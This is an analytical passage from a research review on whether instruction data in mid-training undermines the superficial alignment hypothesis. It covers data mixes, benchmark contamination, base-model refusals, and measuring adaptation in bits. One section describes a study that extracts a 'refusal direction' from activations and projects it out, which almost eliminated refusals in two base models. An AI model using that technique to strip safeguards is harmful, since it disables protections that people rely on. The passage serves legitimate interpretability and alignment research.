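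Ettinger and colleagues' mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens includes about 6.1 billion tokens of instructions with responses. Of these, 5 billion come from Flan, a collection of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions, and 1.1 billion from Tülu 3, a dataset made for supervised fine-tuning. Another 8.3 billion tokens are thinking traces, in which other models work through problems in mathematics, code, science and puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of these for tasks that call for particular habits of reasoning, such as debugging a program or reconstructing a problem from its answer. The researchers used a Python program to check the final answers in other traces and discarded the traces that failed. The mix also has 13.9 billion tokens of questions and answers, including Reddit discussions that GPT-4o mini turned into multiple-choice flashcards. Web pages and scientific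 PDFs make up only about a third of the mix.

The instruction data alone is about 8,000 times the size of the dataset that Zhou and colleagues used to train LIMA. The long-document stage adds more, since two thirds of its data comes from the mid-training mix. If that data was sampled evenly from the mix, Olmo 3 7B was trained on roughly 19 billion tokens of instructions and thinking traces before post-training, compared with 45 billion tokens during post-training.

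Some material appears in both mid-training and post-training. Olmo 3's post-training reuses prompts from Tülu 3, including its safety prompts, with new responses. The mid-training mix also samples from Tülu 3, so the base model has probably already seen many of the same requests, and very likely some refusals.

Looking for a chat template is a poor way to detect instruction data in a base model, because developers can remove the template before training. When Ettinger and colleagues kept the special markers for the user's and assistant's turns in their instruction data, the base model began producing them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.4% to 0%, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. A version with a template in ordinary words scored 46.0%. They eventually removed the template and separated instructions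 from responses with blank lines.

A base model can fail to handle a chat template even after training on billions of tokens of instructions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish when given a chat template, and concludes that the chat format comes from post-training. That conclusion may well be right, but the result reveals little about whether the model had seen instructions in other formats.

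Instruction datasets can also bring test questions into a base model. Flan's makers built it from existing benchmarks, and Ettinger and colleagues found entire test or validation sets in their candidate data. For DROP, a reading test, they removed more than 60,000 training examples from sources such as Flan, and the model's score dropped substantially. GSM8K had leaked completely, but removing the leaked copies improved the model's score, apparently because they were in a different format from the test. Where developers have been less careful to remove test data, a base model's benchmark scores may partly reflect memorized questions.

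### Other ways for assistant behaviour to get in

Deliberately adding instruction data is the most direct way to make a base model behave like an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen2 technical report describes adding "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining to help the model follow instructions and learn from examples in its prompt.

*FineInstructions* (2026) extends the idea to producing instructions on the scale of a whole pretraining corpus. It starts with about 21.5 million real queries from chatbot logs, forums, search engines and existing instruction datasets. A small model replaces specific details with blanks, so a question about the side effects of aspirin might become one about the side effects of any drug. This yields about 18 million templates, each with a description of the kind of document that would suit it. If developers pretrain on such data from the start, there will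 be no checkpoint trained only on raw text.

Base models can also learn assistant behaviour from text that earlier assistants wrote. The Qwen2 report describes using older Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and generate more of it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3 to rewrite web pages about mathematics, and the rewritten pages supplied 5.6 billion tokens of the mid-training mix. A rewritten page may contain no instructions, but an assistant wrote it, so a model trained on it presumably picks up some of the assistant's way of explaining things.

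The remaining possibility is that chatbot answers enter the training data by accident. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted many of its answers online, where crawlers collect them along with everything else. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as its main base model because newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, may have been trained on other models' output. It describes davinci-002 as "relatively 'clean'".

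These possibilities have different consequences for the superficial alignment hypothesis. If a developer adds instruction data before post-training, it has done part of the tuning early. If a model instead picks up chatbot transcripts from the web, it has learned from ordinary pretraining, as the hypothesis claims, but part of what it learned came from another company's post-training.

### Base models that refuse

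Refusals are a good place to look for such traces because models are usually thought to learn to refuse only in post-training. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and the original LLaMA 7B) and to their chat versions. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

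The researchers then asked whether base and chat models refuse by the same internal mechanism. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, on 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction" r. Adding a multiple of r to a base model's activations makes it refuse more. To remove the direction from an activation a, one subtracts the part of a that lies along it:

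a′ = a − (a · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Adding the direction made the base models refuse over 88% of the harmful requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, and this worked even with a direction taken from the chat version. For these two models, tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had.

Critics replied that these weren't base models in the old sense. Qwen2's pretraining included instruction data, and the critics thought the same was probably true of Qwen 1.5. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Filtering could produce refusals without any instruction data, because removing harmful answers leaves refusals as a larger share of the replies to harmful requests.

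The original LLaMA is hard to reconcile with this objection. Its web pages date from before ChatGPT's release, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests, which led one critic to withdraw the objection. Llama-2-7B, whose data ends in September 2022, reportedly refuses as well.

But LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long explanations of why the request was wrong. Steering LLaMA with its own refusal direction often made it reply that it didn't understand or didn't know how to help, and removing the direction hardly changed how often it refused harmful requests. One suggested explanation is that people on the internet often say they can't help because they don't know how. Another commenter found none of this surprising, since a refusal is a plausible continuation of a text in which someone makes a harmful request to an assistant.

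Most likely, some tendency to refuse comes from ordinary human text, and newer base models refuse in a more assistant-like way partly because their training data includes text from earlier assistants. The evidence comes from only three models, and LLaMA is the weakest of them at following prompts in general, which could explain some of the differences. A fair test would need a recent, capable model trained without assistant data.

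### A base model without instruction data

According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, most models released as "base" have "some instruction data baked in". In January 2026 the company released three versions of a model with about 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 13 billion for each token. The TrueBase version is a checkpoint trained on 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data and without lowering the learning rate. The finished base model comes from the same run after 17 trillion tokens, and the Preview version has had light post-training.

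Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, reports that TrueBase scores 80.4% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. Olmo 3's larger base model, which had extensive mid-training on mathematics, scores 80.6%. The models differ too much in size and data for the similar scores to mean much, but TrueBase's result shows that a base model can become good at school mathematics without instruction data.

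The obvious experiment is to compare TrueBase with the finished base model, and Arcee doesn't report one in the announcement or on the model card. The nearest thing is to set TrueBase's scores beside those of Preview:

| Test | TrueBase | Preview |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.5% | 87.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 51.6% | 75.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 40.9% | 63.3% |

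The gaps are large, but Preview had 7 trillion more training tokens than TrueBase, a falling learning rate and some post-training, and Arcee may have prompted the two models differently. Even a direct comparison between TrueBase and the finished base would not separate the effect of instruction data from the effects of annealing and the extra text.

TrueBase is not a model of raw human writing either. Arcee reports that its data partner generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the 17-trillion-token dataset, mostly by rephrasing. The two later phases of training total only 7 trillion tokens, so if the model trained on all of the synthetic text, it saw at least a trillion tokens of it in the first phase, before the TrueBase checkpoint. The release therefore settles whether developers added instructions on purpose, but not how much the model learned from text generated by other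 models.

### What other developers disclose

Arcee is unusually open on this point. Qwen's card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model from February 2026, describes the weights as "pre-trained only" but lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The second line could easily be left over from the chat version's card. But according to the card, Qwen also trained the special markers of its chat template so that users can fine-tune the model efficiently without first teaching it the markers. The base model's training data must therefore have included those markers, and the card doesn't describe the text between them.

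One user who wanted a clean starting point asked Qwen whether it had trained the model on instructions, chats, tool use or worked reasoning before release. The user was willing to count extra training on code or papers as pretraining, and was worried only about deliberate training to act as an assistant. The superficial alignment hypothesis depends on much the same distinction.

Some models have no public base model to examine. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba never released one for Qwen3 32B. They also say that the leading experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards start from models whose pretraining and mid-training data is secret. This makes it hard to tell whether reinforcement learning taught a model something new or brought back what it had seen in mid-training.

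### How researchers guard against the problem

Hewitt and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2024, when they described instruction data in pretraining as "becoming common". To guard against it, they repeated the response-tuning experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

The assurance that this model's pretraining included no instruction data comes from a public exchange with the developers, and it covers only data they included intentionally. Outsiders can check it to some extent, since *OLMo* (2024) came with the full training data. Ai2 (2023) lists the contents of an early version of that corpus as web pages, academic papers, code, Wikipedia and old books, with no instruction datasets or text by other models.

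Ai2 documented this version in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, so its web pages may include some ChatGPT answers, depending on when the pages were crawled. The pages also include forums, where people have been answering each other's questions for decades. Forum answers are consistent with the hypothesis, which says that models learn from exactly this kind of text, but they mean that a dataset with no instruction data can still contain examples of someone answering a request.

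Searching the training data can narrow the possibilities further. OLMoTrace shows which training documents share exact passages with an answer from one of the later OLMo models. It would find a ChatGPT refusal that was copied word for word, but not one that was paraphrased. Tu and colleagues describe the same weakness in the usual methods for removing test questions from training data, which look for matching runs of words and miss reworded questions.

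Each of the cleaner models available to researchers excludes something different:

| Model | Instructions added on purpose | Text written by assistants | Chatbot transcripts from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None reported | None reported | Almost impossible, given the dates |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | None, according to its developers | None listed | Possible |
| Trinity TrueBase | None, according to its developer | Probably over a trillion tokens | Possible |
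| Olmo 3 7B, stage-one checkpoint | None listed | None listed | Likely |

The two older models are the cleanest, but they are much weaker than current ones, so a result that holds for them may not hold for those. Hewitt and colleagues also couldn't simply repeat their check on OLMo 2, released later in 2024 by the same institute, because, according to *OLMo-Detect*, its mid-training collection contains 17 billion tokens of Flan.

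The closest modern substitute is a stage-one checkpoint, such as the one for Olmo 3 7B, which is far better than its 2024 predecessor. Ettinger and colleagues describe its pretraining data as natural text, but the data includes mathematical web pages from as late as September 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release.

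## Whether mid-training makes the hypothesis trivially true

If developers can teach a model to follow instructions before post-training starts, the superficial alignment hypothesis may seem bound to come out true. The argument has three premises and draws two conclusions from them:

1. According to the hypothesis, a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining.
2. Pretraining is whatever training comes before post-training.
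3. Developers now train models on instructions and worked reasoning before post-training.
4. So whatever a model learns from that data counts as coming from pretraining.
5. So the hypothesis is true of current models, however they acquired their abilities.

Published critics mostly call the hypothesis vague or false, and seldom call it trivially true. Hewitt and colleagues come close to arguing that mid-training makes it trivial when they concede that instruction data in pretraining would make their results less surprising. That argument is partly right, but its last step fails.

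### Testing the premises

The first premise omits the hypothesis's other claim, that alignment teaches a model which formats to use. A base model trained to answer questions during mid-training has less left to learn about format in post-training. Early instruction data therefore makes it easier to attribute the model's abilities to pretraining, but it also weakens the claim that the model learns how to answer in post-training.

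The second premise is the most doubtful. Zhou and colleagues describe pretraining as unsupervised training on raw text. In 2023 it hardly mattered whether one defined pretraining by its place in the training sequence or by its data, because for a model like LLaMA both definitions referred to the same training.

Many researchers now define pretraining by its position in the training sequence. *No Second Run* (2026), a report from SII and Xinxu AI on building a 30-billion-weight model from scratch, uses "pre-training" for the whole run of 11.8 trillion tokens. The data includes question-answer pairs and records of AI agents fixing software, a kind of data that developers had mostly used in post-training. Chan and colleagues also count mid-training as pretraining, yet they define base models as models that have seen only unlabelled text. That definition doesn't fit Olmo 3, whose mid-training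 data includes billions of tokens of instructions paired with responses.

The third premise is documented for models whose developers publish their data, but it isn't true of every model. The LLaMA paper reports no instruction data, so the argument doesn't apply to the original LIMA experiment.

Step 4 follows from the three premises. Step 5 does not, because however much a model learned in mid-training, post-training might add very little or might double its scores. Scale AI's *Superficial Alignment* argues that models can learn and apply new information in post-training, which could also be true of mid-trained models. Step 5 needs the further premise that post-training adds little after mid-training, and only experiments can establish that. The hypothesis would be true by definition only if a developer moved all its post-training data into mid-training, leaving post-training with nothing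 to add.

### The same data before and after the base model

A developer can still change the verdict on the hypothesis by changing its training schedule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs start from the same stage-one checkpoint, which scores 20% on a mathematics test. Each lab has the same billion tokens of worked solutions and finishes with the same light preference tuning.

Lab A declares its base model finished and then uses the solutions for supervised fine-tuning. Lab B uses them in mid-training and declares its base model finished afterwards. For simplicity, this example assumes that the order makes no difference to the final model.

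| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-one checkpoint | 20% | 20% |
| Base model | 20% | 60% |
| Final model | 62% | 62% |
| Base score as a share of the final score | 32% | 97% |

Lab A and Lab B train identical final models on the same data, but Lab A calls its model a base model at an earlier point in training. Anyone who compares each base model with its final version will therefore conclude that post-training taught Lab A's model most of its mathematics and Lab B's model almost none.

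Now suppose Lab C copies Lab B and adds a long run of reinforcement learning, which raises the final score to 95%. The base model's share falls to 63%, and the hypothesis looks doubtful again despite the mid-training.

*No Second Run* warns that a developer who introduces fine-tuning data too early can "borrow against post-training", raising the base model's score but reducing the gains from post-training. The base model then accounts for a larger share of the final score partly because the final model is worse than it could have been.

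### Four readings of the hypothesis

The labs reach conflicting conclusions because "learned in pretraining" can mean several things. It can refer to when the model learned something, what kind of data it learned from, how little an adaptation has to add, or whether the base model could already produce the answer. These questions were easy to conflate for LLaMA and LIMA, but they need separate tests when the model is mid-trained.

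| Reading | What would refute it | Does mid-training make it empty? | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| By stage: the model learned it before post-training | Post-training supplies a large part of the ability | Only in the limit, but developers can make it true by moving data | Compare the base model with the final model |
| By kind of data: the model learned it from raw text | Models trained on raw text lack the ability until they see demonstrations | No, but the released base model is the wrong one to test | Train matched models with and without demonstrations |
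| By information: adapting the base model takes very little | No small adaptation reaches the chosen score | No, but success doesn't show that raw text deserves the credit | Look for the smallest adaptation that reaches the score |
| By reach: the base model could already produce the answer | The final model solves problems that the base model misses in many attempts | No, for the same reason | Sample both models many times and compare pass@k |

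Mid-training does the most damage to the reading by stage. A forum essay, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, calls Zhou and colleagues' phrasing "a bit vague" and instead attacks their corollary, that a small set of examples is enough to tune a model. It argues that if the corollary is false, the hypothesis must be false too, whatever exactly it means. The logic is sound, but mid-training has made the corollary much easier to satisfy.

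The reading by kind of data has a different problem, because the line between raw text and demonstrations is blurred. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes choosing pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. A sample of documents is scored for similarity, and a classifier trained on those scores predicts the rest. The chosen documents are still ordinary web pages, and even the best matches are only moderately similar to the questions. But because they were chosen to match the benchmark, a model trained only on raw text may still have had some preparation for it.

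*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes training on documents that are neither demonstrations nor text that people happened to write. The researchers generate documents about a fact, rule or motivation they want a model to absorb, and mix them in equal parts with ordinary mid-training data. The generated documents look like normal pretraining text and contain no user or assistant turns. We therefore can't tell whether a model saw demonstrations just from knowing that it went through mid-training.

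A text could count as a demonstration if it shows a request followed by a suitable response. This definition excludes the alignment documents but includes every helpful answer on Stack Exchange. Anyone testing this reading has to decide how to treat forums, and that decision will affect the result.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend an information-based reading of the hypothesis. They claim that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a relatively short program can get high performance out of a pretrained model. Mid-training is less of a threat to this version because the claim concerns how much one must add to a model, regardless of how the model was trained. The claim could also be false, since a mid-trained model might still need a very large adaptation. However, they decline to specify how short the program must be or how high the performance, because they see no principled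 way to choose, and no measurement can refute the claim until someone sets those thresholds.

The reading by reach also depends on a number, the budget allowed for sampling and search. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in a strict sense it could produce nearly every answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore consider what a model can produce in practice within a limited budget, and call this set of behaviours its accessible support. In their terms, training that makes those behaviours more likely is elicitation, and training that adds to the set is creation.

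Suppose a base model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The probability that it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Whether the answer counts as within the model's reach therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. Li and Liu point out that calling a method supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether it elicits existing capabilities or creates new ones. Mid-training could also do either.

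Whether a model fits the hypothesis can depend on whether we divide its training by stage or by kind of data. Lab B's model fits by stage, since it learned its mathematics before post-training, but not by kind of data, since it learned most of that mathematics from worked solutions. The opposite happens if a hospital trains a finished assistant on new medical papers. The assistant fits by kind of data because it learns from raw text, but not by stage because it learns after the base model was complete.

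A behavior can also take little information to add and still be out of the base model's reach. Suppose an assistant must solve school mathematics problems and end each answer with a certain 12-digit code. The base model can do the mathematics but has never seen the code. Adding the code takes only about 40 bits, but the base model's chance of guessing it is one in a trillion. Conversely, a base model might solve hard problems about once in 1,000 attempts, with no way to tell which attempt is right. The answers are within its reach, but making it reliable could take a lot of training.

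### Two thought experiments

The hypothesis could be tested on a large, modern model trained only on text written before chatbots became common, say before November 2022, with all instruction datasets removed. If a handful of examples turned this model into a good assistant, that would show that human text can supply what an assistant needs, because mid-training could not explain the result. LLaMA is roughly a small version of such a model, and the LIMA experiment, which fine-tuned LLaMA, had encouraging results for conversation.

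The model might also converse well but fail at long mathematics problems until it is given worked reasoning. The reading by kind of data would then be right about conversation but wrong about reasoning, so the verdict can differ between abilities.

Neither outcome would show how a current model learned a skill, though. Even if raw text can teach the skill, a model that was also trained on billions of tokens of demonstrations may have learned it from those. The old text would also contain many demonstrations, such as forum answers and textbooks with solutions. A very strict experiment would remove these too, but then a failure might only show that the model was trained on too little good writing.

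A base model could train on an entire fine-tuning corpus of a million instructions with responses, then behave like an excellent assistant after ten more examples. The hypothesis would easily pass by stage, information and reach. But it would be odd to conclude that alignment is superficial when the model has already trained on a million examples of it. The ten examples work more like a reminder, and if they come from the same corpus, the model may learn almost nothing from them except which of its existing behaviors to use.

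A model's success with ten examples doesn't show how much the corpus contributed. One can check by giving the same ten examples to an otherwise identical model that never saw the corpus. If that model does equally well, the corpus made no difference, and the success can be attributed to pretraining on raw text. If it needs 10,000 examples to catch up, the corpus taught the first model most of what it needed.

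### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, ran something close to this check on 56 base models. They studied what happens when developers use knowledge of a test to choose training data, for example by putting instruction data into pretraining, even if they don't include the test questions. Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't forbid altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

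The researchers split the models at November 2023, around the time when developers began to report such practices. They estimated each model's pretraining compute C from its size and its number of training tokens, and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c marks the compute at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate a newer model is than an older one with the same compute.

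For general knowledge they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and for mathematics GSM8K. They then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. They also tried two tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, that don't normally use lettered options. In this "cloze" format, the model's answer is whichever option it finds most probable as a continuation of the question. These are the gaps between newer and older models, in percentage points:

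| Test | Cloze format | Usual MMLU or GSM8K format | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | – | 19.1 | 0.5 |

The gaps in the middle column are large, and the others are too small to be statistically significant. On the three multiple-choice tests, the newer models' advantage disappears when the lettered options are removed, so they were better at multiple choice but didn't necessarily know more. This is good evidence that a model can learn a format separately from knowledge, much as the hypothesis claims, except that these models learned the format before post-training.

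Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried to produce the gap themselves. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, which put them 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals on task data, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

A more relevant comparison covers three model families: Pythia, trained on texts that probably contained little test-like material; Llama 2, trained mostly on web data; and Qwen 1.5, trained on a mix that deliberately included instruction data. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looks clearly better than the others, and every Pythia model does no better than guessing. After the same fine-tuning, all three follow a similar trend as compute increases. So later fine-tuning seems able to give Pythia whatever Qwen 1.5 gained from its instruction data.

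For multiple choice, it is plausible that Pythia already had the ability and was just unprepared for the test. This is less plausible for mathematics, because 600,000 worked problems come to about 200 million tokens, which is enough to teach a small model some mathematics. The equal scores show that a moderate amount of task data can replace whatever the newer models gained from their own task data, but not whether that gain was readiness for the test or mathematical ability. Some benefit from pretraining clearly remains after the fine-tuning, since models pretrained with more compute still score higher.

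The method could separate the two better if one applied it to a stage-one checkpoint and the mid-trained base model from the same run, giving both the same task data in several amounts. If a few hundred examples close the gap between them, mid-training probably supplied readiness. If the gap closes only after hundreds of millions of tokens, the extra training may have taught the checkpoint what mid-training taught the base model. A gap that never closes would suggest that mid-training gave the base model an ability that this task data can't supply.

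*No Second Run* provides a convenient way to describe such results. It fits a model's score after N units of fine-tuning data with

s(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N / N₀)

where b is the score at the first measurement, N₀ is the amount of data used by then, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. The amount needed to reach a target score s* is then

N* = N₀ · 10^((s* − b) / k)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both models have k = 10, but the mid-trained one starts at b = 60 and the stage-one checkpoint at b = 40. To reach 70, the mid-trained model needs 10 times N₀ and the stage-one checkpoint needs 1,000 times N₀. Mid-training has reduced the later data needed by a factor of 100 without making the model any better at learning from it. A higher k would mean that the model learns more from the same data, which a head start wouldn't explain.

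*No Second Run* also found that base scores don't reliably predict how a model will perform after tuning. It fine-tuned 23 checkpoints of one model on the same data, with two passes for the 13 earlier checkpoints and one for the other 10. Among the earlier ones, the checkpoint with the best base score, 61.41, came third after tuning, while one with 60.76 rose from sixth place to first. These differences are small and the fine-tuning wasn't repeated with other random seeds, so the exact order may be partly luck.

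Evidence from many more benchmarks supports the same conclusion. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the benchmarks' average agreement on how the models ranked from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The better a base model predicted text before fine-tuning, the better it tended to do on the benchmarks afterwards. This fits the idea that pretraining determines much of what a model can become, though several of these base models had instruction data in their pretraining.

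Developers might also try to game this kind of test, but *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, tuning all models before testing leads to a stable outcome in which they rank by their underlying quality. The same analysis shows that ordinary benchmarks have no stable outcome.

A weakness of all this fine-tuning is that it gives the model new information. Wang and Heckel (2026) avoid most of this in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They first use reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer, so that the model learns what the task looks like. They then train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding each attempt that agrees with the majority of the model's own attempts, so the first problem's answer is the only one it learns from that it didn't produce itself.

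They applied this preparation to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions of it that others had post-trained for reasoning. The post-trained versions led by 27 points on average before the preparation, and by almost nothing afterwards. For one Llama model, the preparation raised the base version's score on a set of 500 competition problems from 0.6% to 40.5%. A version trained with reinforcement learning had scored 50.0% in its developers' own test and scored 46.3% after the same preparation, so the gap shrank from 49 points to about 6.

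Much of what post-training seemed to add to these models was readiness to use abilities they already had. This supports the version of the hypothesis that says models learn their abilities before post-training. It can't support the version that says those abilities come from raw text, because the Qwen2.5 base models had probably already trained on questions with answers. Finding out what raw text contributed would require repeating the test on a model that hadn't trained on such data.

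One of the post-trained models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead over the base model after both had the same preparation. It had learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel take this result as a sign that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning itself. Their tests also cut off answers at about 3,000 tokens, which if anything would hold back a model that reasons at length. The base model had very likely seen plenty of questions and answers before post-training, yet post-training still added something that practice alone couldn't match. This result would have been impossible if the hypothesis were trivially true of such models.

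## Measuring superficiality by the information an adaptation needs

Small datasets, small weight changes and short prompts suggest that a base model needs little adapting, but it is hard to compare a thousand examples with a three-question prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare adaptations by file size, since one can write any adaptation as a computer program and measure its length in bits.

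### Task complexity

In their definition, a task T consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a function S that grades each answer. Take school mathematics. If the input x is "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", the answer "five" gets a grade of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. The score of a program P is its average grade over inputs drawn from p:

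score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

The complexity of the task at score d is the length of the shortest program that scores at least d:

C(T, d) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ d }

A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand English as well as calculate. The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

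C(T, d | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ d }

The difference, C(T, d) − C(T, d | θ), is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that score.

A model is (b, d)-adaptable to a task if C(T, d | θ) ≤ b, meaning that b bits or fewer are enough to reach score d. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a pretrained model is (b, d)-adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest, for a fairly small b and a fairly high d. A task is complex if C(T, d) is high, which excludes tasks a short program could do without a model.

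This version avoids the undefined words "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format". It is also consistent with the critics' finding that scores keep rising with more data, since reaching a higher score may require a longer program.

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general. For example, if a task has no input and its only correct answer is a particular string of text, its complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints that string, known as the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Finding this program requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop.

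An upper bound is much easier to get than a lower bound. If a 4,000-bit program scores 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 4,000 bits. But if the shortest program anyone has found is a billion bits long, a far shorter one may still exist. Such measurements can therefore support the hypothesis but not refute it.

### Building short programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues write their programs in Python and count any data or weights file that the script loads as part of the program. They build these programs in three ways.

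**Compressed training data.** The program contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering any questions. To save space, it stores the examples in a code based on the model's predictions, in which a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.01 takes about 6.6. The program decodes a batch with the model, trains the model on that batch, and then decodes the next batch with the updated model. The researchers tried between 8 and 32,768 examples, as well as the full datasets.

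**Small adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. The usual method, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are long, thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, the smallest possible A and B contain 8,192 numbers in total, compared with nearly 17 million in W. At 16 bits per number, A and B take up about 131,000 bits, and a model has many matrices like W. A variant, Bayesian-LoRA, also learns how many numbers to use and how precisely to store them.

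**Compressed prompts.** The program stores a prompt encoded the same way as the training data, decodes it and puts it in front of each question, without changing the model's weights. The prompt contains either examples alone or, as in URIAL, an explanation of the task and two examples.

The length covers only the finished program, not the data or training used to find it. For GSM8K, the researchers trained the adapters on MetaMath, a set of 395,000 problems that extends GSM8K's own training set. For IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable rules such as "use only lowercase", the post-trained Olmo 3 32B Think model wrote the training answers, and the researchers kept the ones that passed the check. A short program can therefore contain the result of a lot of training on a stronger model's answers.

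The code also uses fewer bits to store examples that the model predicts well. Mid-training on worked mathematics could therefore shorten these programs, because the model would have less to learn and each example would take fewer bits.

### What a few hundred bytes can do

The main experiments start from the stage-one checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, before any mid-training. Besides GSM8K and IFEval, they include translation from English to French, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. Without adaptation, the three models solve between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. These are some of the results after adaptation:

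| Model and task | Score after adaptation | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 78.4% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
| All three models, IFEval | Each model's best | Just over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) |

The translation program takes up about as much space as a short paragraph of plain text. Olmo 3 7B's pretraining data takes up 23.7 terabytes at four bytes per token, nearly 50 billion times as much. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the program is compressed and the pretraining data isn't. But even if compression shrank the data to a twentieth of its size, it would still be over two billion times larger than the program.

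Prompts score best among the shortest programs, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. This is expected, since even a small adapter takes up a lot of space before it improves anything. The researchers also tried combining a few stored examples with a few trained numbers that controlled how strongly the model learned from each batch, but this didn't beat the simpler methods.

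A very short program achieves most of the improvement on GSM8K, reaching 72.2%. Getting to 78.4% takes a program about 275 times as long, and even the largest programs barely improve on that. Work with small datasets had already suggested that a little adaptation can greatly improve a model's conversation. These results extend that finding to mathematics, and mid-training can't explain them because the checkpoints hadn't been through it.

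### The missing mid-trained checkpoint

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then ask how training changes the amount of information an adaptation needs. For SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, they build programs for a copy with random weights, for the stage-one checkpoint and for the final post-trained model. With random weights, no program gets Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. These are the best results from the stage-one checkpoints:

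| Stage-one checkpoint | Task | Best score | Bits needed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 5 million |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 68.5% | 25 million |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | 50 billion |

Storing a new value for every weight in SmolLM3 takes about 50 billion bits. For the final models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improve the score. On GSM8K, the number of bits Olmo 3 7B needed for its best score fell from 5 million to about 10,000, a 500-fold drop.

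The researchers conclude that post-training "collapses" the complexity of reaching a high score. But they compare the stage-one checkpoint with the final model and skip the mid-trained checkpoint in between. After stage one, both models they studied trained on more mid-training data than post-training data. The collapse is real, but we can't tell from these results which stage caused it.

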